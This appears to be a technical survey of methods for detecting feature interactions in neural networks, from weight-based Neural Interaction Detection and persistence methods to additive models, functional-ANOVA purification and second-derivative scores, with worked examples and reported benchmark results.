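# Detecting feature interactions in deep neural networks: architecture-specific and model-agnostic measures

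## What counts as a feature interaction

A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more features on a model's output that is not a sum of their separate effects. Features are the model's inputs, such as the columns of a table, the words of a sentence, or the patches of an image. For example, in a network that scores film reviews, "not" and "bad" may each lower the score on their own while "not bad" raises it, so adding a fixed contribution for each word cannot reproduce the scores.

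The idea of a feature interaction is much older than neural networks. In their survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) trace it to the factorial experiments of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at the Rothamsted agricultural station in the 1840s, which included observations at every combination of the factors, and to the two-way analysis of variance that Ronald Fisher published in 1925. Detecting interactions became more important with neural networks because they learn interactions that nobody specified in advance, while the most popular explanation methods score features one at a time. Some methods for finding the interactions in a trained network examine its internal parts, while others use only its outputs on chosen inputs.

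### The formal definition

Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, define the absence of an interaction first. Two features $x_i$ and $x_j$ do not interact in a function if it equals the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on $x_i$ and one that does not depend on $x_j$. The same idea covers larger sets. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, call a set $I$ of features a non-additive interaction of $f$ if and only if there are no functions $f_i$, each ignoring its own feature $x_i$, such that

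$$f(x) = \sum_{i \in I} f_i(x_{\setminus i}).$$

The order of an interaction is the number of features in $I$, so a pairwise interaction has order two. A feature's main effect is the part of its effect that does not depend on the other features.

The function $x_1x_2 + \sin(x_2+x_3+x_4)$ contains the pairwise interaction $\{1,2\}$ and the three-way interaction $\{2,3,4\}$. Features 1 and 3 do not interact, because no term contains both $x_1$ and $x_3$. Differentiating once with respect to each of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ confirms the three-way interaction, because it gives $-\cos(x_2+x_3+x_4)$, which is not zero everywhere. If the function were a sum of functions that each lacked one of these three variables, the result would be zero everywhere, since each term disappears when differentiated with respect to the variable it lacks.

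The sine term also shows that an interaction need not be a product. Even $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ has one.

A three-way interaction can exist only if all three of its pairs interact. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the triple $(x_2, x_3, x_4)$ did not interact, $f$ would equal $g+h$, with $g$ ignoring $x_2$ and $h$ ignoring $x_3$. Adding the zero function, which ignores $x_4$, gives the three-part sum that rules out a three-way interaction. A search for three-way interactions can therefore skip any triple with a non-interacting pair. The converse is false. Sorokina and colleagues give the example $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3$, where every pair interacts but the triple does not.

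### Baselines and the mixed difference

We cannot check the definition by trying every possible set of functions $f_i$, so many practical tests compare the model's output with features present and with features absent. Since most networks cannot run with an input missing, these tests replace absent features with a baseline, which can be a blank token in a sentence, a black image, or values drawn from a distribution. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest are set to the baseline.

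Take a sentiment model and the two words "not" and "bad", with these invented numbers:

- $v(\text{neither}) = 0$
- $v(\text{"not"}) = -1$
- $v(\text{"bad"}) = -2$
- $v(\text{"not bad"}) = 1$

The mixed difference is the value with both words, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither:

$$1 - (-1) - (-2) + 0 = 4.$$

On its own, "not" lowers the score by 1. Next to "bad", it raises the score by 3, from $-2$ to $1$. These two effects differ by 4, and making the same comparison for "bad" gives the same difference.

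Trained models also show this pattern. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, compared two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, predicted positive sentiment with 98.2% confidence, and their method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch predicted negative sentiment with 97.6% confidence, and the method found mostly negative interactions, in pairs such as "movie" and "bad".

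With more than two features, the mixed difference also depends on its context $C$, the set of other features that are present:

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C).$$

If $i$ and $j$ do not interact and the baseline is a fixed input, the mixed difference is zero in every context, because each of the two functions in the sum cancels out. A single non-zero value therefore proves an interaction, but a zero in one context does not rule one out. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zeros, the mixed difference of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero when $x_3$ is absent and $x_1x_2x_3$ when it is present. The choice of baseline can also hide an interaction. For $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ at the input $(1,1)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives $2-1-1+0=0$, and a baseline of $(-1,-1)$ gives $2-0-0+0=2$.

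### Pure interaction, average interaction and group total

Several different quantities go by the name "the interaction" of a set of features. The pure interaction is what the set adds beyond all its smaller subsets. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend or the Möbius coefficient, and its formula extends the mixed difference to any number of features:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

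For a pair $T$, the pure interaction $m(T)$ is the mixed difference with every other feature at the baseline. Pure interactions and main effects add up to the output, with $v(S)$ equal to the sum of $m(T)$ over all subsets $T$ of $S$, including the empty one. For "not bad", the sum is $0-1-2+4=1$.

The group total, $v(S)-v(\emptyset)$, is the whole effect of the set, including main effects. An average interaction is the mean of the mixed difference over contexts, so it also includes a share of every larger interaction that contains the pair. The best-known averages are the Shapley-based indices, which differ in how they weight the contexts.

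Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, separate these quantities on the function $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. They also define a "full" interaction, for which all the other features are present. At the input $(1,1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, the pair $x_1, x_2$ gets four different numbers:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value for $x_1, x_2$ | Value for "not bad" |
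|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | mixed difference, $x_3$ absent | 1 | 4 |
| Average interaction | mean over both contexts, equal weights | 1.5 | 4 |
| Full interaction | mixed difference, $x_3$ present | 2 | 4 |
| Group total | $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)$ | 3 | 1 |

The first three agree on "not bad" only because the example has no third word.

Terms vary between papers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call the pure interaction "marginal" and define an average interaction as a weighted sum over the subsets of a group. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines the "order" of an interaction between two variables as the size of the context, so a tenth-order interaction in that paper still involves only two features.

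Two features can also interact by the formal definition yet have a pure interaction of zero. Three-way XOR outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. It has a three-way interaction, so every pair must interact. If fair coin flips replace absent inputs, the expected output is $1/2$ until all three inputs are known, so the pure interaction is zero for every pair and $+1/2$ or $-1/2$ for the triple. Averaging over contexts moves part of the triple's effect onto the pairs. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that on this function some published indices give every pair zero and others give it $+1/4$ or $-1/4$. A zero score for a pair is therefore weak evidence that the two features act separately.

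### Detection, attribution and the scope of a score

Interaction detection means deciding which sets of features interact, while interaction attribution means giving each set a signed share of one prediction. Detection needs a cut-off as well as a score. Sorokina and colleagues compare a model that is allowed to use an interaction with one that is not, and count the interaction as real if the restricted model's loss of accuracy exceeds three standard deviations of the unrestricted model's performance. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a method for image classifiers, instead fixes the number of sets, reporting five per image for both its own method and the rival Archipelago.

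In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) present Archipelago, which detects interactions with squared mixed differences and then attributes with the group total. They object to using the mixed difference for both tasks. Two words with similar meanings, such as "bad" and "awful", can together lower a score by less than the sum of their separate effects. Their mixed difference is then positive, and reading it as an attribution would suggest that the pair made the review sound better.

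The objection is fair as far as reading the sign goes, but totals for overlapping groups count shared effects twice and miss interactions that cross from one group to another. Tsang and colleagues therefore merge overlapping interactions into disjoint sets, so that the totals add up to the output minus the baseline output, a property known as completeness. Pure interactions and main effects together add up to the same difference without any merging.

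Scores can also be local, describing one prediction, or global, describing the whole model. The formal definition is global because it concerns the function over all its inputs. Scores that depend only on a network's weights are also global, since the weights don't change between inputs. Archipelago's scores are local because they compare one input with one baseline. The two features in $x_1x_2$ interact, but their mixed difference is zero for any input where $x_1$ equals its baseline value. Fumagalli and colleagues build global versions of the same quantities by replacing the single prediction in $v(S)$ with the variance of the predictions across the data, or with the negative of the model's expected loss.

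### Interaction is not correlation

A feature interaction is a property of the function that maps features to an output, whereas correlation is a relation between features in the data. Sorokina and colleagues call the two "completely unrelated", and Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, also describe interaction as how features behave inside a predictive model. The function $x_1+x_2$ has no interaction however strongly its inputs correlate, and $3x_1x_2$ has one even if its inputs are independent.

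However, correlation can produce a pair term when the value function averages over the values that absent features usually take given the present ones, instead of using a fixed baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues show that a linear function then has a non-zero pair term whenever its features correlate. Take $x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with both features normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Knowing one feature raises the expected value of the other to 0.9, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1.9$, while $v(\{1,2\}) = 2$ and $v(\emptyset)=0$. The mixed difference is $-1.8$, even though the function has no interaction. It reflects the redundancy of the two features in the data, which may be worth knowing, but it is not evidence that the model combines them non-additively.

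### How much of the network a method needs

A hidden unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. Interactions arise at this nonlinear step, since a network that only took weighted sums would be additive. The most common such function is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which is flat below zero and a straight line above it. The gradient is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input, and the second derivatives measure how those slopes change. An attention layer updates each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of surrounding words, and it computes the weights from the words themselves.

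The most restrictive methods require a particular network architecture. Neural Interaction Detection (Tsang et al., 2017) looks for features with large weights into the same unit of the first hidden layer, and uses the weights in later layers to estimate that unit's importance. Janizek and colleagues point out that the method applies only to plain feed-forward networks, not to those with convolutions, recurrent units or attention.

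Contextual decomposition is less restrictive. It splits the signal at each layer into a part due to the chosen features and a remainder, so it can cover any type of layer that has a splitting rule. It was designed for LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and later work added rules for convolutions and max-pooling. In 2020 Janizek and colleagues saw no straightforward way to extend it to attention, although the 2021 survey by Tsang and colleagues lists a sampling-based variant that Jin and colleagues had already applied to BERT, a language model built on attention layers. Methods that read attention weights need no splitting rules, but they work only on networks that have attention.

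Gradient methods need only a function that is differentiable where they evaluate it. Integrated Hessians (Janizek et al.) averages second derivatives between the baseline and the input, and it applies to almost any differentiable network. ReLU is a problem because its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but it can be replaced with a smooth approximation after training.

Whether a gradient method counts as architecture-specific is a matter of degree, and the literature is divided. Fumagalli and colleagues class gradient methods as model-specific because they require gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include Integrated Hessians among methods whose scores depend only on the function and not on how a network implements it. Both descriptions are correct, because a gradient method needs access to the network but gives the same scores to two differentiable networks that compute the same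 function. This property is called implementation invariance, and methods that read weights do not guarantee it.

Model-agnostic methods need only outputs on chosen inputs, so they also work on decision trees and on models available only through a prediction service. Their drawback is that they can require many model evaluations. Computing the pure interaction of a set of $s$ features with a fixed baseline takes $2^s$ evaluations, and computing an exact Shapley-based average over $d$ features takes $2^d$. Archipelago needs a number of evaluations roughly proportional to the square of the number of features because it checks each pair in only two contexts, one with all the other features present and one with all of them at the baseline.

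## Interactions read from a network's weights

Inputs to a feed-forward network can interact only if a hidden unit combines them, and the network's weights show which inputs each unit combines. Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses these weights to score sets of features and needs no data once the network is trained.

### Why interacting inputs share a hidden unit

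If the features in a set $I$ interact in a feed-forward network, at least one unit in the last hidden layer must have paths of non-zero weights from all of them. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in that layer. Suppose every unit lacked such a path from at least one feature in $I$, and so did not depend on that feature. We could then group the units by the first feature each one lacks. The output would be a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of $I$, which is the definition of no interaction.

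In practice this result rules out few possible interactions, because training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero and nearly every unit has a path from every input. NID therefore also measures how strongly a unit combines a set of features. To keep the search fast, Tsang and colleagues apply the measure only to the first hidden layer.

### The strength formula

The strength of a set $I$ at unit $r$ of the first hidden layer is

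$$\omega_r(I) = z_r \cdot \min_{i \in I} |w_{ri}|,$$

where $w_{ri}$ is the weight from input $i$ to the unit and $z_r$ measures how much the unit can influence the output. To compute $z_r$, multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then add up the products. For example, if a unit feeds two later units through weights of $2$ and $-1$, and those units have output weights of $1$ and $3$, then $z = 2\cdot1 + 1\cdot3 = 5$. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, the matrix form is

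$$z^\top = |w^y|^\top\, |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(2)}|,$$

where $w^y$ holds the output weights and $W^{(\ell)}$ the weights into layer $\ell$.

The number $z$ is an upper bound on the absolute value of the output's gradient with respect to the hidden unit. By the chain rule, this gradient is a sum over the same paths, where each path contributes the product of its signed weights and the slopes of the activation functions along it. Since the slope of ReLU is 0 or 1, each path contributes at most the product of its absolute weights in absolute value. The bound can be loose because paths with opposite signs partly cancel in the gradient but not in $z$. In the example, the gradient with both later units active is $2\cdot1 - 1\cdot3 = -1$, while $z = 5$.

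Tsang and colleagues considered six ways to average the incoming weights, including the minimum. They wanted an average that is zero when any weight is zero, never falls when a weight grows, and is less sensitive to changes in weights that are already large. These conditions exclude the maximum, the root mean square and the arithmetic mean, leaving the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. In tests on ten synthetic functions, the minimum ranked the most true interactions above the first false one.

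A calculation for a single unit also supports the minimum. Tsang and colleagues approximated $\max(0, \alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2)$ by the best-fitting quadratic for inputs between $-1$ and $1$, and used the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ as the strength of the interaction. If $m$ is the smaller and $M$ the larger of the two absolute weights, the size of this coefficient is

$$m\left(0.75 - 0.15\,\frac{m^2}{M^2}\right).$$

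The factor in brackets always lies between 0.6 and 0.75, so the minimum $m$ alone is a good approximation.

### The ranking on a two-unit network

At each hidden unit, NID sorts the inputs by absolute weight and takes the top two as a candidate set, then the top three, and so on up to all $p$ inputs. This gives only $p-1$ candidate sets per unit, although the number of possible sets grows exponentially with $p$. If several units yield the same set, NID adds the set's strengths across those units.

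Take the network

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(3x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.1x_3) - \text{ReLU}(0.2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_3).$$

With only one hidden layer, $z$ is the absolute output weight of each unit.

| Unit | Proposed set | $z$ | Smallest incoming weight | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $\{1,2\}$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First | $\{1,2,3\}$ | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | $\{2,3\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | $\{1,2,3\}$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

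The final ranking is $\{1,2\}$ with 4, $\{2,3\}$ with 1 and $\{1,2,3\}$ with 0.4. The pair $\{1,3\}$ is not a candidate at either unit. A variant of NID for pairs scores every pair at every unit, which gives 4.2 for $\{1,2\}$, 1.2 for $\{2,3\}$ and 0.4 for $\{1,3\}$.

A larger set can outrank its subsets, even though adding a feature never raises a set's smallest weight, because different units may yield different candidate pairs but the same candidate triple. Suppose two units have $z=1$ and absolute weights of $(3, 2, 1.8)$ and $(1.8, 2, 3)$. The first yields $\{1,2\}$ and the second $\{2,3\}$, each with strength 2, but both yield $\{1,2,3\}$ with strength 1.8, so the triple's total strength is 3.6.

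To choose a cut-off for the ranking, Tsang and colleagues train an additive model with one small network for each feature and one for each of the top $K$ sets, increasing $K$ until performance on held-out data stops improving. On California housing prices, a median of two interactions closed 99% of the performance gap between a model without interactions and the original network. The strongest interaction was between longitude and latitude. When the task was to distinguish the letters A–M from N–Z, the method returned a single interaction of all 16 features, which accurately describes the network but is not much use as an explanation.

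### Tests on ten synthetic functions

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten functions of ten variables with known interactions. For each function, they generated 30,000 data points and trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers. They used both a plain network and MLP-M, which adds a small separate network for each feature so that main effects do not have to pass through shared hidden units.

Tsang and colleagues compared NID with four older methods. Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests the interaction terms of a linear model for significance, and hierarchical lasso selects pairs of features through a penalised regression. RuleFit computes a statistic from averaged predictions. Additive Groves is the tree-based method of Sorokina and colleagues.

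The table gives the AUC for pairs, which is the probability that a true interaction receives a higher score than a false one. Random scores would give 0.5. One column shows the average over all ten functions, and the others show five of the functions individually.

| Method | Average | $F_2$ | $F_4$ | $F_5$ | $F_6$ | $F_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANOVA | 0.721 | 0.468 | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
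| Hierarchical lasso | 0.698 | 0.636 | 0.634 | 0.625 | 0.730 | 0.571 |
| RuleFit | 0.764 | 0.698 | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.666 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| NID, plain network | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| NID, MLP-M | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

NID's lead over Additive Groves comes mostly from $F_5$ and $F_6$. On the other eight functions, Additive Groves and NID with MLP-M both average 0.93, while NID with the plain network averages 0.91. Tsang and colleagues suggest that tree-based models may lack the capacity to fit the functions where Additive Groves does badly. The scores also depend on how well each model learned the function, since NID cannot find an interaction that the network did not learn.

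NID has a clearer advantage in speed. For interactions of any order, it recovered about as many true interactions as Additive Groves while running orders of magnitude faster. It also scaled to a problem with 1,000 features and 950 true pairwise interactions, where it reached an AUC of 0.984.

NID did worse when the true interactions were not nested. In a test with products of two to five features, it found only 19% to 30% of the true interactions at each order, because the sets it proposed were always subsets or supersets of each other. Shooter, a method that assumes interactions are products, found at least 96%. NID also often misreports the three pairwise interactions in $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$ as a single three-way interaction. Correlated features can cause further errors, as they can for other methods.

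### Interactions that the weights get wrong

Two inputs can share a hidden unit without interacting. Tsang and colleagues give a counterexample, which with all weights of size 1 is

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = x_1+x_2.$$

The function is additive, yet each unit gives the pair a strength of 1, so NID's total is 2. Changing the minus sign between the two units to a plus gives $|x_1+x_2|$, which does have an interaction, but NID's total is still 2. The formula cannot distinguish the two functions because it uses absolute values. The quadratic approximation above keeps the signs, so its $x_1x_2$ coefficients for the two units, $0.6$ and $-0.6$, cancel in the additive case.

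A different network can compute the same sum, $x_1+x_2$, by calculating $\text{ReLU}(x_1)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2)-\text{ReLU}(-x_2)$. No unit receives both inputs, so NID gives the pair a strength of zero. NID therefore lacks implementation invariance.

Tsang and colleagues argue that such exact cancellation is very unlikely in a trained network, because random fluctuations keep the weights from matching. But approximate cancellation is enough to make NID overstate an interaction. If the second unit's output weight is $-0.99$ instead of $-1$, the function becomes $x_1+x_2+0.01\,\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$. The interaction is then very small, but NID's score only falls from 2 to 1.99.

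NID can also report false interactions because it ignores biases. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are between $-1$ and $1$, $x_1+x_2+2$ is never negative, so $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+2)$ equals $x_1+x_2+2$ and the inputs don't interact. NID still gives the pair a strength of 1.

NID can miss interactions too, because it considers only those formed in the first hidden layer. The function $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2)-1)$ outputs 1 when two binary inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise. This is an interaction, but the inputs are first combined in the second layer, so NID scores it zero.

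### Sparsity penalties and MLP-M

To reduce false interactions, Tsang and colleagues train the network with a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which shrinks connections that contribute little to accuracy. The type of penalty made little difference in their tests, where six versions, including penalties on whole groups of weights, gave average AUCs between 0.93 and 0.95.

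A sparsity penalty does not remove the counterexample. The two-unit version of $x_1+x_2$ has six weights of size 1, while the version with separate units has eight, so the penalty favours the version with the false interaction.

MLP-M handles this case better. Tsang and colleagues apply the penalty only to its main network, so main effects add less to the penalty when the one-feature networks represent them. The AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on $F_2$ and from 0.85 to 0.996 on $F_4$. Both functions have main effects that the plain network had turned into false interactions.

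But MLP-M can also miss an interaction by fitting it as main effects. On $F_6$ its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.98 for the plain network. That function contains the term $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$, which is close to a constant plus $\frac12(x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2)$ when at least one of the variables is near $-1$ or $1$. The one-feature networks fitted these three parabolas, so the main network learned little of the interaction. Neither remedy guarantees that a shared unit indicates an interaction, or that the main network captures every interaction.

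### Persistence through all the layers

NID summarises everything above the first hidden layer in one number per unit. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), which follows connections through every layer.

PID divides all absolute weights by the largest weight in the network. It then lowers a threshold from 1 towards 0 and keeps only the connections at or above it. For a given hidden unit, the birth of a set of features is the threshold at which all of them first have paths to the unit and the unit has a path to the output. The set's death is the threshold at which another feature gains a path to the unit. The difference between the two thresholds, called the persistence, is the set's strength at that unit, and PID combines it over all the units that propose the same set.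 Birth depends on the weakest connection that the set needs, whereas NID multiplies weights along each path and adds up the paths.

In the two-unit network above, the largest weight is 4. At the first unit, $\{1,2\}$ has its birth at $2/4=0.5$ and its death at $0.1/4=0.025$, when $x_3$ joins, so its persistence is 0.475. At the second unit, the persistence of $\{2,3\}$ is $0.25-0.05=0.2$. PID therefore ranks the pairs in the same order as NID.

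Liu and colleagues prove that small changes to the normalised weights cause only small changes in the scores, for any set that PID detects both before and after the change. They argue that one extra round of training should not overturn the ranking. However, PID can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it changes neither the function nor NID's score. If we do this to the first unit in the example, the largest weight becomes 6 and both pairs have a persistence of 0.133, so PID no longer ranks $\{1,2\}$ first.

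Liu and colleagues ran PID and NID on the same trained networks for the ten synthetic functions. PID had an average AUC of 0.957 and NID 0.951. PID's largest advantage was on $F_2$, where it scored 0.804 and NID 0.776, while NID was slightly ahead on $F_{10}$. The average gap of 0.006 is smaller than the difference between NID's 0.951 here and the 0.92 that Tsang and colleagues had reported for it on the same functions with the same network structure. Liu and colleagues think later layers mattered little in these networks, though PID also stayed ahead when they varied the architecture and the strength of the penalty.

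They also added the ten strongest interactions as new features for random forests on five real datasets. On data from an Amazon employee-access competition, the forests reached an AUC of 0.846 with PID's interactions, 0.832 with NID's and 0.838 with neither. On the other four datasets, the scores with PID's and NID's interactions differed by less than 0.006.

### Networks built from separate terms

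Another approach is to design the network so that its interactions are visible. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018), Tsang, Liu and colleagues showed why this might be necessary by training standard networks on $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. With common weight penalties, the first hidden layer kept the two pairs separate, but nearly every second-layer unit that captured either pair had paths from all four inputs. The function has no four-way interaction, so these paths reveal little about its structure. This also helps explain why NID works as well as it does with only the first layer.

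NIT splits the network above the first hidden layer into separate blocks and adds up their outputs. A gate for each feature and block determines whether the feature can enter. Let $\hat k_i$ be the number of open gates for block $i$, $\tilde B$ the number of blocks in use, and $K$ the highest order that the user wants to allow. The training penalty is

$$\max\left(\max_i \hat k_i - K,\ 0\right) + \frac{\lambda}{\tilde B}\sum_i \hat k_i.$$

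The left-hand term penalises blocks with more than $K$ features, and the right-hand term favours small blocks. Once every block is within the limit, a second phase of training holds the gates constant and fits the remaining weights.

If two features never enter the same block, they cannot interact, whatever the blocks' weights. Sharing a block does not guarantee an interaction, though, because the block may simply add the two features. Tsang and colleagues also note that training is not guaranteed to find the correct interactions.

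NIT separated $x_1x_2$ from $x_3x_4$. Its accuracy on real data shows how much the higher-order terms mattered. On California housing prices, blocks of at most two features gave an error of 0.448, almost the same as a standard network's 0.445. On bicycle rentals, the error was 0.31 with at most two features per block and 0.240 with four, compared with 0.22 for the standard network.

*An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation* (2020) adapts this design. It gives each feature its own piecewise linear function for main effects and uses the penalty to push the blocks towards modelling pairs of features.

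Neural additive models fix the terms before training. In the basic version, each feature has its own network and the model adds up their outputs, which excludes interactions altogether. An any-order neural additive model also has networks for pairs or larger sets:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T} f_T(x_T),$$

where each network $f_T$ receives only the features in $T$. A plot can show each one-feature term as a curve and each pair term as a heat map.

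### Main effects inside pair terms

These plots can mislead because the same function has many decompositions. Adding any function of $x_1$ to the pair term $f_{12}$ and subtracting it from $f_1$ leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ has two main effects and a pair term, but it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1$, which appears to have no main effects.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) removes this ambiguity by moving any part of an interaction term that fewer features can explain into the terms for those features. For a pair term stored as a table, the algorithm subtracts each row's mean and adds it to the main effect of the row's feature. It does the same for the columns and repeats until every row and column mean is zero. It then subtracts each main effect's mean and adds it to the constant.

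Take logical AND, which outputs 1 only if both binary inputs are 1, and suppose all four input combinations are equally likely. If the pair term initially contains the whole function, the algorithm changes it as follows:

| $x_1, x_2$ | Original pair term | After removing row means | After removing column means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
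| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each main effect is now $-0.25$ for an input of 0 and $0.25$ for an input of 1, and the constant is $0.25$. Applying the same procedure to logical OR gives the same pair term with opposite signs. Both functions therefore contain an XOR-patterned interaction of the same size, plus main effects.

The result depends on the distribution of the data, as a pure interaction depends on its baseline. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, purification turns their product into

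$$x_1x_2 = -0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + (x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5).$$

The main effects account for six-sevenths of the product's variance and the interaction for one-seventh. If the inputs are instead uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the product has no main effects and the interaction accounts for all the variance.

When features are independent and draws from the data replace absent ones, the purified pair term equals the pure interaction. Purification also resolves the ReLU counterexample. If a pair network computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$, purification moves the whole function into the main effects and the constant, leaving a pair term of zero.

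Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to tree-based models, for which it is exact because their outputs are constant within each cell of a grid. A neural network would first need a piecewise-constant approximation. On the California housing data, the original longitude–latitude term placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error. In a model of intensive-care mortality, purification substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, even though training had fitted main effects before interactions. Models that fit main effects first, as many additive models do, can therefore still need purification.

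### Provable explanations for any-order additive models

Individual predictions may still be hard to explain when a model's terms are visible. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies sufficient explanations, which are sets of features that guarantee the predicted class as long as they keep their values, however the other features vary within a permitted range. The goal is to find the smallest such set using a verifier, a program that proves whether a network has a property for every input in a region. Earlier work had shown that for additive models without interactions, the number of verifier calls needed grows only linearly.

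Refaeli and colleagues prove that interactions remove this advantage. Even when the number of features per term is bounded, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as it is for general neural networks. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the search requires exponentially many calls to the verifier. This is because terms share features, so the worst value of a feature for one term may not be the worst for another.

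They identify two cases in which the problem becomes tractable again. One uses a stricter requirement, called strong sufficiency, under which each term can choose its own values for the features that vary. Suppose a model has the terms $f_{12}$ and $f_{23}$, and a candidate explanation fixes $x_1=x_3=1$ and lets $x_2$ be 0 or 1:

| $x_2$ | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
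| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is positive either way, so fixing $x_1$ and $x_3$ is sufficient for a positive prediction. It is not strongly sufficient, because $f_{12}$ could use $x_2=0$ while $f_{23}$ uses $x_2=1$, which makes the sum $-4$. Since strong sufficiency lets terms use different values for the same feature, the algorithm can bound each term's worst loss separately and then search for the smallest set whose total loss cannot change the prediction. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may contain more features than the smallest sufficient set.

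The other case requires sparse interactions. We can connect every two features that appear in the same term, then merge all the terms within each connected group. If the groups are small, the algorithm can treat each one as a single term. Different groups share no features, so strong and ordinary sufficiency coincide and the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient set for the original model. Limiting the order of the terms is not enough to keep the groups small, because a chain of pairs $\{1,2\}, \{2,3\}, \{3,4\}$ and so on connects all the features.

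Refaeli and colleagues tested both cases on nine tabular datasets with pairwise models, comparing their explanations with those of two greedy methods that remove features one at a time as long as the verifier can still prove sufficiency. With strong sufficiency, their explanations were smaller on average than those of both greedy methods on only four datasets, although their algorithm was faster on eight. In the sparse case, their explanations were smaller on all nine. On a German credit dataset, the average explanation used 31% of the features, compared with 66% and 55% for the greedy methods.

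The sparse models must leave out some interactions, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly in the tests. On the bicycle data, a model with all pairs was 92.3% accurate and a sparse one 91.6%. Allowing four-way terms raised the sparse model's accuracy to 93.0%, but the larger groups made the search for explanations much harder.

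## Interactions read from second derivatives

The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ measures how fast the slope of the output $f$ in $x_i$ changes as $x_j$ changes. It is zero everywhere if the two features do not interact. For example, it is 0 for $x_1+x_2$ and 1 for $x_1x_2$. Because it depends only on the function the network computes, it avoids the false interactions that can be inferred from the weights, as when two hidden units cancel each other.

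In a smooth function, the mixed difference is the total of the mixed derivative over the rectangle between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$, with the other features held fixed:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \int_{x_i'}^{x_i}\int_{x_j'}^{x_j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\; dx_j\,dx_i.$$

A function's Hessian is the table of all its second derivatives. The simplest derivative-based score is the input Hessian, the Hessian at the input we want to explain. It covers only one point of the rectangle, and it can be zero there even for features that interact strongly.

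### Kinks and flat regions

Second derivatives can miss interactions in ReLU networks, because every ReLU network is piecewise linear and its input Hessian is therefore zero wherever it exists. For example, $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ has constant slopes on each side of the line $x_1+x_2=0$, so its mixed derivative is zero on both sides and does not exist on the line. Yet its mixed difference between $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ is 2. The whole interaction comes from the jump in slope at the line, and an input almost never lies exactly on it.

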